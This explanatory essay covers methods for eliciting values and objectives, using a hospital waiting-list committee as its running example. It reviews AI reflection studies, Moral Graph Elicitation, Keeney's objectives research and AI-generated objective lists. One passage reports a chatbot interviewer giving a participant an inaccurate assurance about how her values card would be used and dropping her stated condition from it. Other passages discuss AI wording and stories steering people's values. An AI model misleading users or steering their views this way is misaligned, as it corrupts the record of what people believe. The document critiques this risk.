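In October 2026, Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and MIT, published a randomised test of whether a private conversation with an AI improves the group discussion that follows. They recruited Americans online, and 1,173 completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a short briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by local police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7 and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways.

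- In 128 groups, each member talked with the AI reflector, which ran on Google's open model Gemma 4.
- In 132 groups, each member reflected alone in writing.
- In 131 groups, each member watched an unrelated video.

The first two conditions used the same three questions. Participants considered their current view and the main reason for it; what they knew, did not know or might be assuming; and how someone with a different view might argue. Each group then discussed its policy for ten minutes in an anonymous text chat with no AI present.

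Li and colleagues scored the chats with the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme that Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for political debate. The adapted version rates each relevant message on seven dimensions:

- whether the speaker responds to others
- how completely the speaker justifies a demand
- whether the justification appeals to the common good
- respect for the groups that the policy affects
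- respect for other people's demands
- respect for counterarguments
- attempts to find a compromise

A bare demand earns 0 for justification, and a message with two complete justifications earns 3. A speaker who ignores counterarguments earns 0, and one who acknowledges and values them earns 3. The group's score is the average of its messages' total scores.

Groups that used the AI reflector scored higher than those that watched the video (d = 0.31) and those that reflected in writing (d = 0.27), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. About 62% of the AI reflector groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The AI reflector groups averaged 0.23 points higher than the video groups. For scale, the four participants whose transcripts appear in the paper scored between 3.8 and 7.4. Written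 reflection made no detectable difference compared with the video, so giving members the same questions on paper may not be enough.

It is less clear what improved. When the dimensions were analyzed separately, the only statistically significant difference was that AI reflector groups justified their positions more fully than groups that had reflected in writing. One transcript suggests how this might happen. A participant supported the Medicaid rule on the principle that people who receive help should contribute. When the AI reflector asked how the requirement would work in practice, the participant admitted not knowing, and later noticed that the rule was circular, because people need health to work but would have to work to get health care. In the group discussion, this participant accepted the principle but warned that the rule could be unfair to people in poor health. A participant in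 the writing condition had also noted gaps, but was still asking what the previous policy had been when the discussion began.

Admitting a gap in knowledge does not seem to be enough to improve discussion. About 42% of people who reflected in writing said they lacked knowledge of the policy, compared with 22% of those who talked to the AI reflector. People who admitted this rated their own understanding lower but did not discuss the policy any better. For the hospital committee, it probably makes sense to follow "I don't know" with another question or a chance to look up the answer.

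#### Who benefited, and when opinions changed

The benefit appeared in the 303 groups whose members started on different sides, where the AI reflector raised scores by d = 0.38 over the video and d = 0.30 over writing. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the three conditions scored about the same, but with so few groups, the uncertainty range includes a gain as large as in the divided groups. Members of these 88 groups also became more extreme in their views during discussion, by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This happened in all three conditions, whereas views in divided groups barely became more extreme. A committee whose members already agree would probably benefit more from adding a dissenting member than from improving its interviews.

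The conversation with the AI reflector also changed when people moved.

| | AI reflector | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their agreement score before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between support, neutrality and opposition before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion (7-point scale) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change over the whole study | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

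People in the video groups caught up during the discussion. Since 17% of them had changed their score after watching an irrelevant video, some of the early movement must be noise. Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the AI reflector did not steer people overall. The average direction of change was also similar across conditions, which is reassuring, but averages cannot show whether a given person ended up where they would have without the reflector. An interview can therefore change the views it records. A committee that wants to know what its members thought at the start should keep each member's first answer as well as the corrected one.

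#### How far the result goes

Gemma 4 was both the AI reflector and the judge of the discussions. If talking to it led people to write in a style that it rates highly, their scores would rise even if their arguments were no better. Li and colleagues had a second Google model rescore every message, and its group scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. Human raters also scored 108 messages. Their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, but their scores for respect for affected groups showed almost no correlation with Gemma's. These checks make a serious scoring problem less likely, but they can't rule out that the raters all favor a certain style.

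More importantly for a committee, the index measures how people talk, so a group could score well by justifying its demands and respecting opponents while leaving out the most important objective. The participants were also anonymous strangers who talked for ten minutes and had nothing to decide, so the experiment could not test whether private questions keep a surgeon's rank from influencing what a patient says. After the discussion, participants in all three conditions gave similar answers on most survey questions, including how well they understood the other side. The result is a good reason to try a short private conversation when a group is divided, but it is not evidence that the group will end up with better objectives.

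### From an interview to a moral graph

Participants relied on memory to bring their reflections into the discussion, but a committee also needs a written result that others can inspect. Klingefjord and colleagues designed one as part of Moral Graph Elicitation, a five-step procedure for working out which values a chatbot should follow when it answers the public.

First, a chatbot interviews each person about a concrete question. In the trial, participants chose one of three messages that someone might send to ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in replying. The GPT-4 chatbot then asked what they themselves paid attention to in similar choices.

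It then writes a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of the things the person attends to. The list leaves out anything that matters to the person only as a means to something else. The patient's card might be titled "People who have gone quiet" and list nights lost to pain, work someone has had to give up, and phone calls that have stopped.

This level of detail can reveal differences between people who use the same word. In one example, "honesty" becomes three cards. One person attends to the strength of the evidence, another to how a listener could misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. Members of the hospital committee who all want a "fair" list could likewise find that they mean different things by "fair". Each card gives the committee something specific to turn into an objective, but the committee still has to decide what it wants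 more or less of.

In the third step, the system removes duplicates. It compares each new card with the existing ones, and a language model judges whether two would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things. If so, the person sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by their card after this step. A small committee could skip this step, since members can compare cards themselves and may care about differences between cards that a model would merge.

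In the fourth step, participants judge which of two values is wiser in a given context. By the paper's definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B in that context, perhaps because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with something else. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser.

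The answers produce the moral graph, in which each card is a point and each arrow runs to the value that participants considered wiser. One of the three messages came from a parent whose ten-year-old would not do his homework, and a small part of the resulting graph looks like this:

```
                        when dealing with motivation
Inspiring discipline  -------------------------------->  Igniting curiosity

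Fostering a healthy family environment
        (no arrow to or from "Igniting curiosity")
```

Participants agreed that someone who moved from valuing discipline to valuing curiosity had learned something, because both are meant to give a child a sense of achievement and curiosity does this better. They saw no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment. A parent who switched between those two would be changing what they cared about, and neither value provided a basis for deciding when the other should matter less.

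The arrows also let judgements build on each other. If one participant considers A wiser than B and another considers D wiser than A, the first judgement indirectly supports D too. The procedure ranks the cards with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Using PageRank assumes that such judgements can be combined in this way, which Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

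The graph includes an arrow only when people largely agree on its direction. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, a pair is dropped if a substantial minority sees it the other way or if the answers are too scattered. This rule suits someone who wants guidance for a chatbot, but a committee should keep the dropped pairs because they show where its members disagree.

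### The trial and what came after

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose the parent's message, one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, or one asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

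Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process. The paper's summary reports that 89% thought the final graph was fair, but the question they answered was narrower. Participants saw their own card beside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% said theirs had ended up in a fair position. That is a good result, since many had just seen another value placed above their own, but they were judging only three of the 85 cards. About 75% said they had gained respect for other participants.

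Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the graph would bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts. They looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the graph as more judgements came in, but fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This is the result they hoped for, but it concerns only one value, which about 13 of those participants had expressed.

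All these figures describe how people felt about the process before its result had affected anyone. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked. For a hospital committee, those consequences would begin with the first reordered list.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea mostly in theory, using the moral graph as an example of a "thick model of value". A preference ranking leaves out people's reasons. A written principle such as "be helpful" gives a reason, but it does not settle what helpfulness requires when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A thick model adds rules about what counts as a value and how values relate to each other. With such a model, an assistant whose user wants "healthy living" might ask whether she cares about vitality and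 joy in movement or about her test results. The paper also describes hypothetical AI representatives that use moral graphs to negotiate for citizens faster than regulators can act. It leaves open whether the method would work with larger and more diverse populations, and how to tell real help with a moral decision from subtle manipulation.

Since then, the Meaning Alignment Institute has sought testers for a social app meant for research on AI agents that would bargain with companies on behalf of groups of consumers. In February 2026, it published a post on the character of AI models.

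### Does "wiser" assume a view of moral progress?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that ranking values by wisdom does not require settling what moral progress is, which philosophers dispute, because the method needs only local comparisons. A person can recognise that one way of choosing improved on another without a theory of the ultimate good, much as a parent can tell that she handles arguments better than she used to. Edelman and colleagues add that the method specifies the form that values take but not their content, as a grammar does for sentences.

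I think this reply is only partly successful, because the form already excludes some moral views.

 

A card lists things to notice when choosing, so it has no natural place for a strict duty, which holds whatever else one notices. In one interview that the paper prints in full, the participant began by saying that abortion was murder and that the girl should not have one. The chatbot asked about her own experience, and the interview ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as progress from an ideological statement to the value beneath it. That may be right, but her claim was about what is wrong for everyone, whereas the card records a concern for people who share her faith. On the hospital committee, the family doctor's view that poorer patients have a claim to go first could lose its force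 in the same way.

The stories cause a more practical problem. GPT-4 was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants heard a case for the change before they judged it. One could easily write a story about a surgeon who learns to look beyond tissue damage to a patient's whole life. Another story could describe a doctor who learns to put damage first after her sympathy for patients in pain leads her to miss one who is quietly deteriorating. Many readers might call both doctors wiser. A fair test would write stories in both directions for every pair of values and show each to a random half of the participants. If an arrow reversed when the story did, it would reflect the writing more than the values.

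Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may bias the stories, and that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the stories with real accounts, taken from participants' own interviews, of how their values changed. They also acknowledge that participants may understand "wiser" differently from how it is defined.

### Does the interviewer's wording shape the card?

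The chatbot writes the card, and the participant can ask for changes until it seems right. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a polite interviewer may approve a well-written card that says only roughly what they meant. Edelman and colleagues describe this risk in systems that collect values as free text, where they say it becomes hard to tell people's own preferences from "model-suggested options that users simply accept". The same criticism applies to their example, since you can't tell from a card's fixed format who supplied its content.

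In a worrying exchange in the printed interview, the participant objected to the "Religious Adherence" card because she could not encourage people of other faiths to follow those faiths. The chatbot answered that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her. That seems to be wrong, because the procedure was meant to combine cards into guidance for a model that everyone would use. She objected again, received the same assurance and finally agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without adding her condition to the card.

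One participant's case doesn't show how common this was. Klingefjord and colleagues can cite the high rates of endorsement, and the finding that people whose first messages sounded ideological felt as well represented as others. But endorsement is weak evidence, because the people who approved the cards had just been through the interview that produced them. A reader of *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, the post that announced the method on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the results would change if the process varied in sensible ways. A committee could test this on a small scale by interviewing a member twice with different wording and comparing the cards.

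*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) lists open problems with AI interviewers, including how many follow-up questions to ask, how to phrase them, and what effects the interviewer's being artificial has. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines deliberate influence, using chatbots built to favour either moral duties or the best overall consequences. The experimenters measured whether participants' moral leanings shifted in the same direction, then asked participants how they would vote on 11 invented policies. An interviewer not built to influence people would presumably have a weaker effect, but its designers should still test for one.

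### Signs of a bad interview

A slogan on the finished card is the easiest fault to spot. "Patients first" would suit every member of the hospital committee but would not change any patient's place on the list. The interviewer can return to the two invented patients and ask which one should rank higher according to the card. If the member cannot say, the interview ended too early. A slogan is fine at the start of the interview, since many people need one to get started.

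Leading questions are harder to notice, especially for the person who asks them. *SparkMe* (2026), on an AI system for semi-structured interviews, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates what the person said. "Isn't it unfair that quiet patients wait longer?" presupposes that they do and suggests that this is unfair, while "What did you notice about the woman you chose?" does neither. By this standard, even the AI reflector's single competing consideration is leading, because it introduces an argument the person did not raise. That is acceptable if the interviewer has already recorded the person's own answer. The same concern is a good reason to leave the opponent's view until late in the conversation.

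If the interviewer supplies most of the ideas in the transcript and the member mainly answers "yes", the card probably expresses the interviewer's values rather than the member's. The same is true if the card's key words never appear in anything the member wrote.

A card can also look specific even though its owner would not defend it. Before the meeting, the interviewer can ask the member to explain the card in their own words and to name a case where following it would be uncomfortable. The patient might say that his card would sometimes put a man who cannot sleep ahead of a woman whose condition could worsen, and that he would accept this for a delay of two weeks but not two months. If he would rather drop the card than accept any such case, it needs rewriting. If he accepts such a case with a condition, the condition should go on the card, in his words, before anyone else on the committee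 reads it.

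## Drawing up the list of objectives

Each member of the hospital committee now has a card describing what they care about. The committee has to turn the cards into one list of objectives for comparing ways to order patients. The usual method is Keeney's value-focused thinking, in which people list everything they hope a decision will achieve and separate means from fundamental objectives before they compare options. But each card covers only what came up in one interview, so the cards may leave out a lot.

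### How much people leave out

People who know a subject well may still omit many of their objectives when asked to list them, though decision analysts long assumed otherwise. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested that assumption on business students. In the first study, MBA students were asked to imagine that they had not yet chosen a business school and to write down every objective relevant to the choice. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28 and noted which of these matched something they had already written. The 62 students who followed the instructions had written 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6 on the master list, and 7.6 of those matched nothing they had written.

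Many of the missing objectives were important. The students ranked their top ten, and 71% had missed at least one of their own top five. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the omissions, because students who wrote short lists did not later tick more new objectives than the others.

In the second study, students ranked their objectives a week after ticking them, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The third study was about choosing a summer internship, a decision that was still open. Students had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through, and still missed about half.

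| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school | Business school | Summer internship |
| Students in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked but missed at first | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | no ranking |
| Missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | no ranking |

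In the third study, the students rated the objectives from 1 to 9 instead of ranking them. The objectives they had thought of averaged 7.4, and those they had missed averaged 6.8.

Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, which its parent had built from about a dozen acquisitions. In 1995 he began helping the company set out its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about groups they had barely mentioned, and sent each of them a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The executives had named 14 of them on average (36%), and only one had named more than half. Only six of the 12 named an objective for customers, and only one named an objective for society, although Keeney's questions covered both. The managers agreed as a group that the full list described the company's objectives. Their agreement is weaker evidence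 than the students' private ticks, because people can easily agree with a list in front of colleagues.

### Whether the master list reminds or persuades

A master list may give people new objectives as well as remind them of ones they already had. A student who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" may tick it because it sounds good, without having wanted it from an internship before. If people often form preferences when asked about them, some of the "missed" objectives may have been new.

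Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and had little reason to look thorough. In the third study, the researchers also added an objective to the ratings, about mentoring other employees, that no student had mentioned and that was not on the master list. Its average rating was only 2.9. An ordinary objective that only five students had ticked averaged 4.7, well below the 6.8 for missed objectives. The students were also generous when they matched their own lists to the master list. One counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers. The true number of missed objectives may therefore be higher.

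These replies show that the students did not approve of everything, but a student could still have adopted an objective on reading it and rated it sincerely days later. A follow-up experiment provides better evidence. People tried a second time to list their objectives before they saw any master list, and they added several that they rated as highly as their first ones. Nobody had suggested these objectives to them, so at least part of the gap must come from incomplete searching. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that a fuller list leads to a better decision.

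### Prompts that help

In the follow-up experiments reported in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney first had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them 36 possible objectives and asked why they had missed so many. About half of those who answered said they had thought too narrowly. One said, "[I] got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things." Roughly a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

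A reanalysis of the 2008 data found that students produced more objectives than expected in their best category and fewer in their worst, which seemed to confirm the narrowness. However, the researchers chose each student's best and worst categories after counting, so chance alone would produce some, and perhaps much, of that difference.

The experiments on remedies for missed objectives are more informative. In one, 20 doctoral students wrote down an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then received category headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added 4.5 more. But they also had a second chance to think, so either that or the headings could have helped. When another group of MBA students had headings from the start, they wrote more objectives than students without them (12.7 against 9.2) but missed just as many on the master list (7.9).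 Students who instead saw four sample objectives missed 10.8. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

The last experiment compared ways of asking 295 students for a second attempt at listing their objectives for choosing an internship. Each had first listed about six. Most then read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones matter just as much.

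| Request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 |

Of the students who were politely asked to review their lists, 80% added nothing. A high target worked best, and it does not seem to have caused much padding. Students who had to add nine objectives stopped at about five, and across the whole experiment the added objectives were about as important to people as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28). The headings did not reliably improve on the warning alone.

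Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to roughly double their first list. If a member of the hospital committee has written five objectives, the chair or an AI interviewer could say that most people miss about half of their objectives and ask for five more. Just asking "Anything else?" would probably produce very few.

### Pooling the lists

The committee can use the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, to combine its lists. It is called "nominal" because members first work alone, as a group in name only. The version adapted to the hospital has five steps.

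1. Each member writes down objectives in silence for about ten minutes, using their card. The chair gives the warning and asks everyone to double their list.
2. Members take turns to read out one objective at a time. The chair records it in the member's own words, and nobody argues about it yet. Members may add anything that another person's objective brings to mind.
3. Members ask what the objectives mean and combine duplicates. Nobody may delete an objective because they disagree with it.
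4. The chair takes each objective and asks, "Why does that matter?"
5. The committee arranges the fundamental objectives in a hierarchy and keeps the means objectives on a separate list.

The committee should leave out the ranking that ends the standard technique, because members do not yet know how much of each objective is at stake. Taking turns prevents a surgeon from reading out ten objectives before a patient has spoken. The private stage also seems to produce more objectives. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block found that people working alone came up with more ideas between them than groups working face to face, and judges rated those ideas better.

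The fourth step takes the most care. Suppose the manager has written "cut last-minute cancellations". Asked why, she says an empty slot means one fewer operation. Asked why that matters, she says patients then wait longer in pain. For her, avoiding cancellations is a means to reducing harm. But one of the patients once fasted and found someone to look after his children, then learned that morning that his operation was cancelled. He thinks that was bad in itself. The committee now has a new fundamental objective, to reduce the distress of not knowing when surgery will happen.

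The same stated objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. Bond and colleagues give the example of learning, which some students want only for a higher salary and others enjoy for its own sake. The chair should therefore ask everyone who listed an objective why it matters to them. The chair can stop asking when the answer goes beyond what the decision can affect, such as "so that people can live good lives".

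Asking why leads up the hierarchy, and another question has to lead down. Guidance on environmental decisions from Oppla, an online knowledge platform, recommends asking for the means of achieving each objective to find the ones below it. This may help to find measures, but it can also put means objectives back into the list. It seems safer to ask which parts of an objective matter. For the hospital, the result might be:

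```
Order the waiting list well
    Reduce harm to patients while they wait
        Lasting damage
        Pain that prevents work or sleep
        Distress from not knowing when surgery will happen
    Share the waiting fairly
        Reduce the longest waits
        Narrow the gap in health between richer and poorer areas
```

### Nine properties of a good set

Keeney lists nine properties that a set of objectives should have. The failures in this table all come from imagined drafts of the hospital's list.

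| Property | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Every objective matters to finding the best option | "Improve the design of appointment letters" |
| Controllable | The choice can affect every objective | "Reduce the number of people who need new hips" |
| Complete | The set covers everything that could reasonably affect the choice | No objective mentions pain |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | "Respect patients", with no agreed sign of more or less respect |
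| Operational | The group can get the information it needs | "Reduce sleepless nights", when nobody records sleep |
| Decomposable | People can judge each objective without knowing the results on the others | Separate lines for the chance of damage and its severity |
| Nonredundant | No benefit counts twice | "Reduce pain" and "reduce the need for painkillers" |
| Concise | Similar objectives form one group | Six lines for six kinds of pain |
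| Understandable | Everyone affected can follow the wording | "Minimise RTT breaches", which only the manager understands |

Decomposability is the least obvious of the nine. How much a high chance of damage matters depends on whether the damage would be a scar or a lost leg, so a committee can't sensibly score the chance by itself. Combining chance and severity into a single objective, "expected lasting damage", solves the problem.

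The properties also conflict. Members who worry about completeness will add objectives, making the list less concise and probably more redundant. It makes sense to aim for completeness first and trim the list later, because a duplicate is much easier to notice than an omission.

### How good are AI-generated lists?

An AI model can produce twenty plausible objectives in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), Simon and Siebert used Keeney's nine properties to assess the quality of such lists. They chose six published papers in which decision analysts had developed objectives for an organisation or a policy. The topics were evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, military energy use, cybersecurity, automated driving and early-stage drug development. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o mini a one-sentence request and, separately, a detailed prompt that explained the nine properties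 and asked for fundamental objectives only.

They then scored the twelve lists from 1 to 7 on each property. The properties that mostly concern single objectives had fairly high median scores: 6.25 for understandable and 5 each for controllable, measurable and operational. The other medians were 3 each for essential and nonredundant, 2.75 each for complete and decomposable, and 2 for concise. Eleven of the twelve lists had exactly 20 objectives, many of which were means rather than ends. Both lists for evacuating buildings left out the risks to rescue workers and the effects on friends and relatives.

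The detailed prompt hardly helped. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six. Simon and Siebert report a Cliff's delta of 0.06, where 0 means that neither set of scores tends to be higher and 1 means that every score in one set is higher than every score in the other.

They tried two further techniques on the cybersecurity and drug development lists. One was to add Keeney's step-by-step suggestions for finding objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal option. The other was to criticise the model's first list and ask for a revision. The suggestions alone gave a delta of 0.17 over the detailed prompt, the criticism alone gave 0.23, and the two together gave 0.39. With both, each list shrank to six objectives and the nonredundancy scores rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness improved for cybersecurity (from 3 to 4) but fell slightly for drug development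 (from 5 to 4.5). The criticism came from experts in decision analysis, so a committee without such an expert should not expect the same improvement.

Simon and Siebert each rated every list alone, and after discussion their separate scores were very close. At least one author of each original paper then reviewed the joint scores and found them generally reasonable, with a few adjustments. However, the raters knew that an AI had written every list, and they did not score the experts' lists on the same scale. The scores therefore identify faults in the AI's lists but do not show how an ordinary committee would compare. Keeney, who reviewed the two evacuation lists, thought they were "better than most individuals could create", but said that nobody should use either for a serious analysis because they mixed means with ends.

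The results are also old by AI standards. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), the press release about the study, names four AI tools, but every scored list came from GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now far weaker than newer ones. Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts on the other tools and found much the same faults, though Gemini's lists were shorter. One of Gemini's lists had only six objectives, but two of them, using more renewable energy and relying less on fossil fuels, overlapped heavily.

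A current model would probably score higher, especially at separating means from ends, but there is little later evidence. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič took ChatGPT and DeepSeek through every stage of DEX, a method for building decision models from criteria. The chatbots helped substantially with collecting and structuring the criteria, but sometimes carried out steps inconsistently or wrongly. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs*, published in March 2026 in the same journal as Simon and Siebert's study, proposes a framework for comparing what people and models contribute to a decision and applies it to two benchmark cases.

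### From two lists to six objectives

Simon and Siebert recommend a four-step procedure that uses AI for brainstorming and wording and leaves the final set to people.

1. People brainstorm a list, and then an AI model produces its own.
2. People merge the two lists by hand. They check whether any objective that appears in only one list is essential and nonredundant.
3. The AI model improves the wording of each objective, and people make the set concise and decomposable.
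4. The group checks the whole set against the decision and goes back to an earlier step if something is wrong.

Simon and Siebert's example concerns energy decisions in a department of defence. They invented a deliberately rough list of nine objectives to serve as the human list, and an AI model wrote a list of twelve. Six objectives appeared in both lists in some form. To these the researchers added one objective found only in the human list and two found only in the AI list. The model reworded the resulting nine objectives, and the researchers then reduced them to six.

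| Objective after rewording, in short | Came from | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep operating during energy disruptions | Both lists | Combined into "minimize vulnerability of supply and logistics" |
| Protect energy systems from attack | AI list | Combined into the same objective |
| Protect air, water and land | Both lists | Kept |
| Rely less on sources that adversaries control or that may fail | Both lists | Kept |
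| Keep personnel safe | Both lists | Kept |
| Get more value per dollar | Both lists | Became "maximize net economic impact" |
| Use less energy without losing mission capability | Human list | Became "maximize mission capability" |
| Improve operational readiness | Both lists | Removed as a means to mission capability |
| Reduce the weight and complexity of energy systems | AI list | Removed because other objectives cover its effects |

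The final list is much easier to use than the original 21 lines, but some of its objectives may be only means to other ends. Relying less on adversaries' energy looks like a means to making the supply less vulnerable, so the two objectives overlap. Simon and Siebert say that, for the organisation as a whole, reducing vulnerability may be only a means to mission capability and safety.

The change to the energy-saving objective is more worrying. Someone who wanted the department to use less energy would find an objective about military capability in its place. Simon and Siebert explain that other objectives already cover the effects of using energy, which may be right, but the person who proposed the energy-saving objective should have a chance to disagree. The merge also dropped domestic jobs and political friction from the human list and the health effects of energy from the AI list, without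 giving a specific reason for each. All three matter to people outside the department. A real group should write down why it drops each objective and show the reason to whoever suggested that objective.

### Why people should list first

Simon and Siebert have people brainstorm before they see the AI's list, so that the list does not anchor their thinking. The experiment with sample objectives gives some support for this, since students who saw just four examples missed more objectives. No one in that experiment saw an AI list, though, and a list of twenty might remind people of more objectives than it makes them overlook. Members who have already written their own lists can still benefit from the reminders. In the 2010 experiments, a list of about 30 possible objectives helped people find more even after they had tried hard on their own.

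Having members list their own objectives before they see the AI's would matter even if the AI's list were excellent. After reading a polished list, members would have less reason to keep searching, and nobody could tell afterwards which objectives were their own. Different models may also emphasise different things. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared six popular models with 100 American crowdworkers on 30 everyday tasks. The values reflected in a model's answers, such as environmentalism or charity, often differed from those in people's answers and in other models' answers. Two committees that began with lists from different models could therefore have different priorities without noticing.

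Some software generates the list without first asking people for their objectives. *CritLens* (2026) describes recent tools that turn a collection of documents into a full set of criteria and compare their importance, on the implicit assumption that the result is good enough to use directly. Oppla advises asking the people concerned for their objectives first, only then asking an AI whether there are any others, and never asking it which objectives to include or exclude.

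The hospital committee should therefore see the AI's list after it has pooled its own. Each member can then privately mark any new objective they would defend and say which patients it would move up or down in priority. The committee can leave out any new objective that nobody marks, however sensible it sounds.

### Checking the list for faults

A long list of objectives can be useful. Bond and colleagues imagine a set of 30, of which 19 help people to invent options, eight help to rule out poor ones and only five enter the formal comparison of the remaining options. But 30 is too many if the committee tries to score every option on all of them. To shorten the list, members can take two realistic ways of ordering patients and ask whether each objective would favour one over the other. They can leave any that wouldn't out of the comparison but keep them on file, in case a new option makes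 them relevant.

To find double-counting, members can imagine that one objective improves while everything else on the list stays the same, and ask whether anyone would care. Suppose cancellations fell but nobody waited less, suffered less or worried less. If no one would care, reducing cancellations belongs on the list of means. If the manager says she would still care because every empty slot wastes money, cost is missing from the list of objectives.

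Missing objectives are harder to notice when they affect people who are not in the room, because nobody present will complain. The committee can list every group that the order of the waiting list affects, such as carers, patients who don't speak English, people whose family doctors have not yet referred them, and emergency patients who need the same beds. It then writes the objective that covers what could happen to each group beside that group's name. An AI model can help to identify the groups, but someone should ask the people in them what they want. A carer might say that she loses a week's pay when the hospital gives short notice, which neither the committee nor the AI had listed.

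## Mapping the values and disagreements in a discussion

When the hospital gives short notice, the carer loses a week's pay. Her remark about this doesn't clearly fit the committee's list of objectives, which includes the distress that short notice causes but not lost pay. The committee could file the remark under distress or take it as a sign that the list is wrong. If the hospital invites everyone on the waiting list to comment, the committee will face that choice hundreds of times. It will also have to work out which people who use the same words want the same thing.

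### Sensemaking step by step

Guan and Rieh review the main theories of sensemaking, which describe how people handle material like this. Daniel Russell and colleagues (1993) defined sensemaking as repeatedly searching for a way to represent information and encoding the information in that representation, to answer a particular question. In the model of Gary Klein and colleagues (2006), a frame determines which data people treat as relevant, and people change the frame in response to the data. Karl Weick stressed that people in organisations make sense of things together, through talk and action, so the meaning is not located in any one person's mind.

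The hospital committee could turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. It collects the comments word for word and notes who made each one.
2. It proposes a frame, such as "medical need against time waited".
3. It fits each comment to the frame.
4. It keeps a separate pile of comments that don't fit. The carer's lost pay goes there, and so does a man who would rather have a fixed date in six months than an uncertain one in three.
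5. It changes the frame when the pile shows a pattern. Both of these people want to plan their lives around the operation, so the committee adds "being able to plan" and re-sorts the earlier comments, since some of those under "time waited" may belong there.

People are most likely to skip the fourth step, because leftover items look like a sign of careless sorting. A ready-made AI summary usually has no leftovers. Guan and Rieh argue that someone who receives such a summary only judges whether it is plausible and never builds an understanding they could defend. They propose a shared workspace that keeps competing interpretations side by side, each linked to its evidence, until people choose between them. Nobody has yet tested this design, but a committee can do much the same on paper.

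### Sorting people by their votes

Polis, an open-source platform from 2012, maps opinions without interpreting any text. The organiser writes some short statements. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on each one, and can add statements for others to vote on. Its best-known use is a Taiwanese consultation on how to regulate Uber. If the six members of the hospital committee voted on four statements, their votes might look like this table, where 1 means agree and −1 means disagree.

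| | Lasting damage outranks pain | Longest wait first within each category | Move poorer areas up the list | Two weeks' notice for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Surgeon 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Manager | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Family doctor | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

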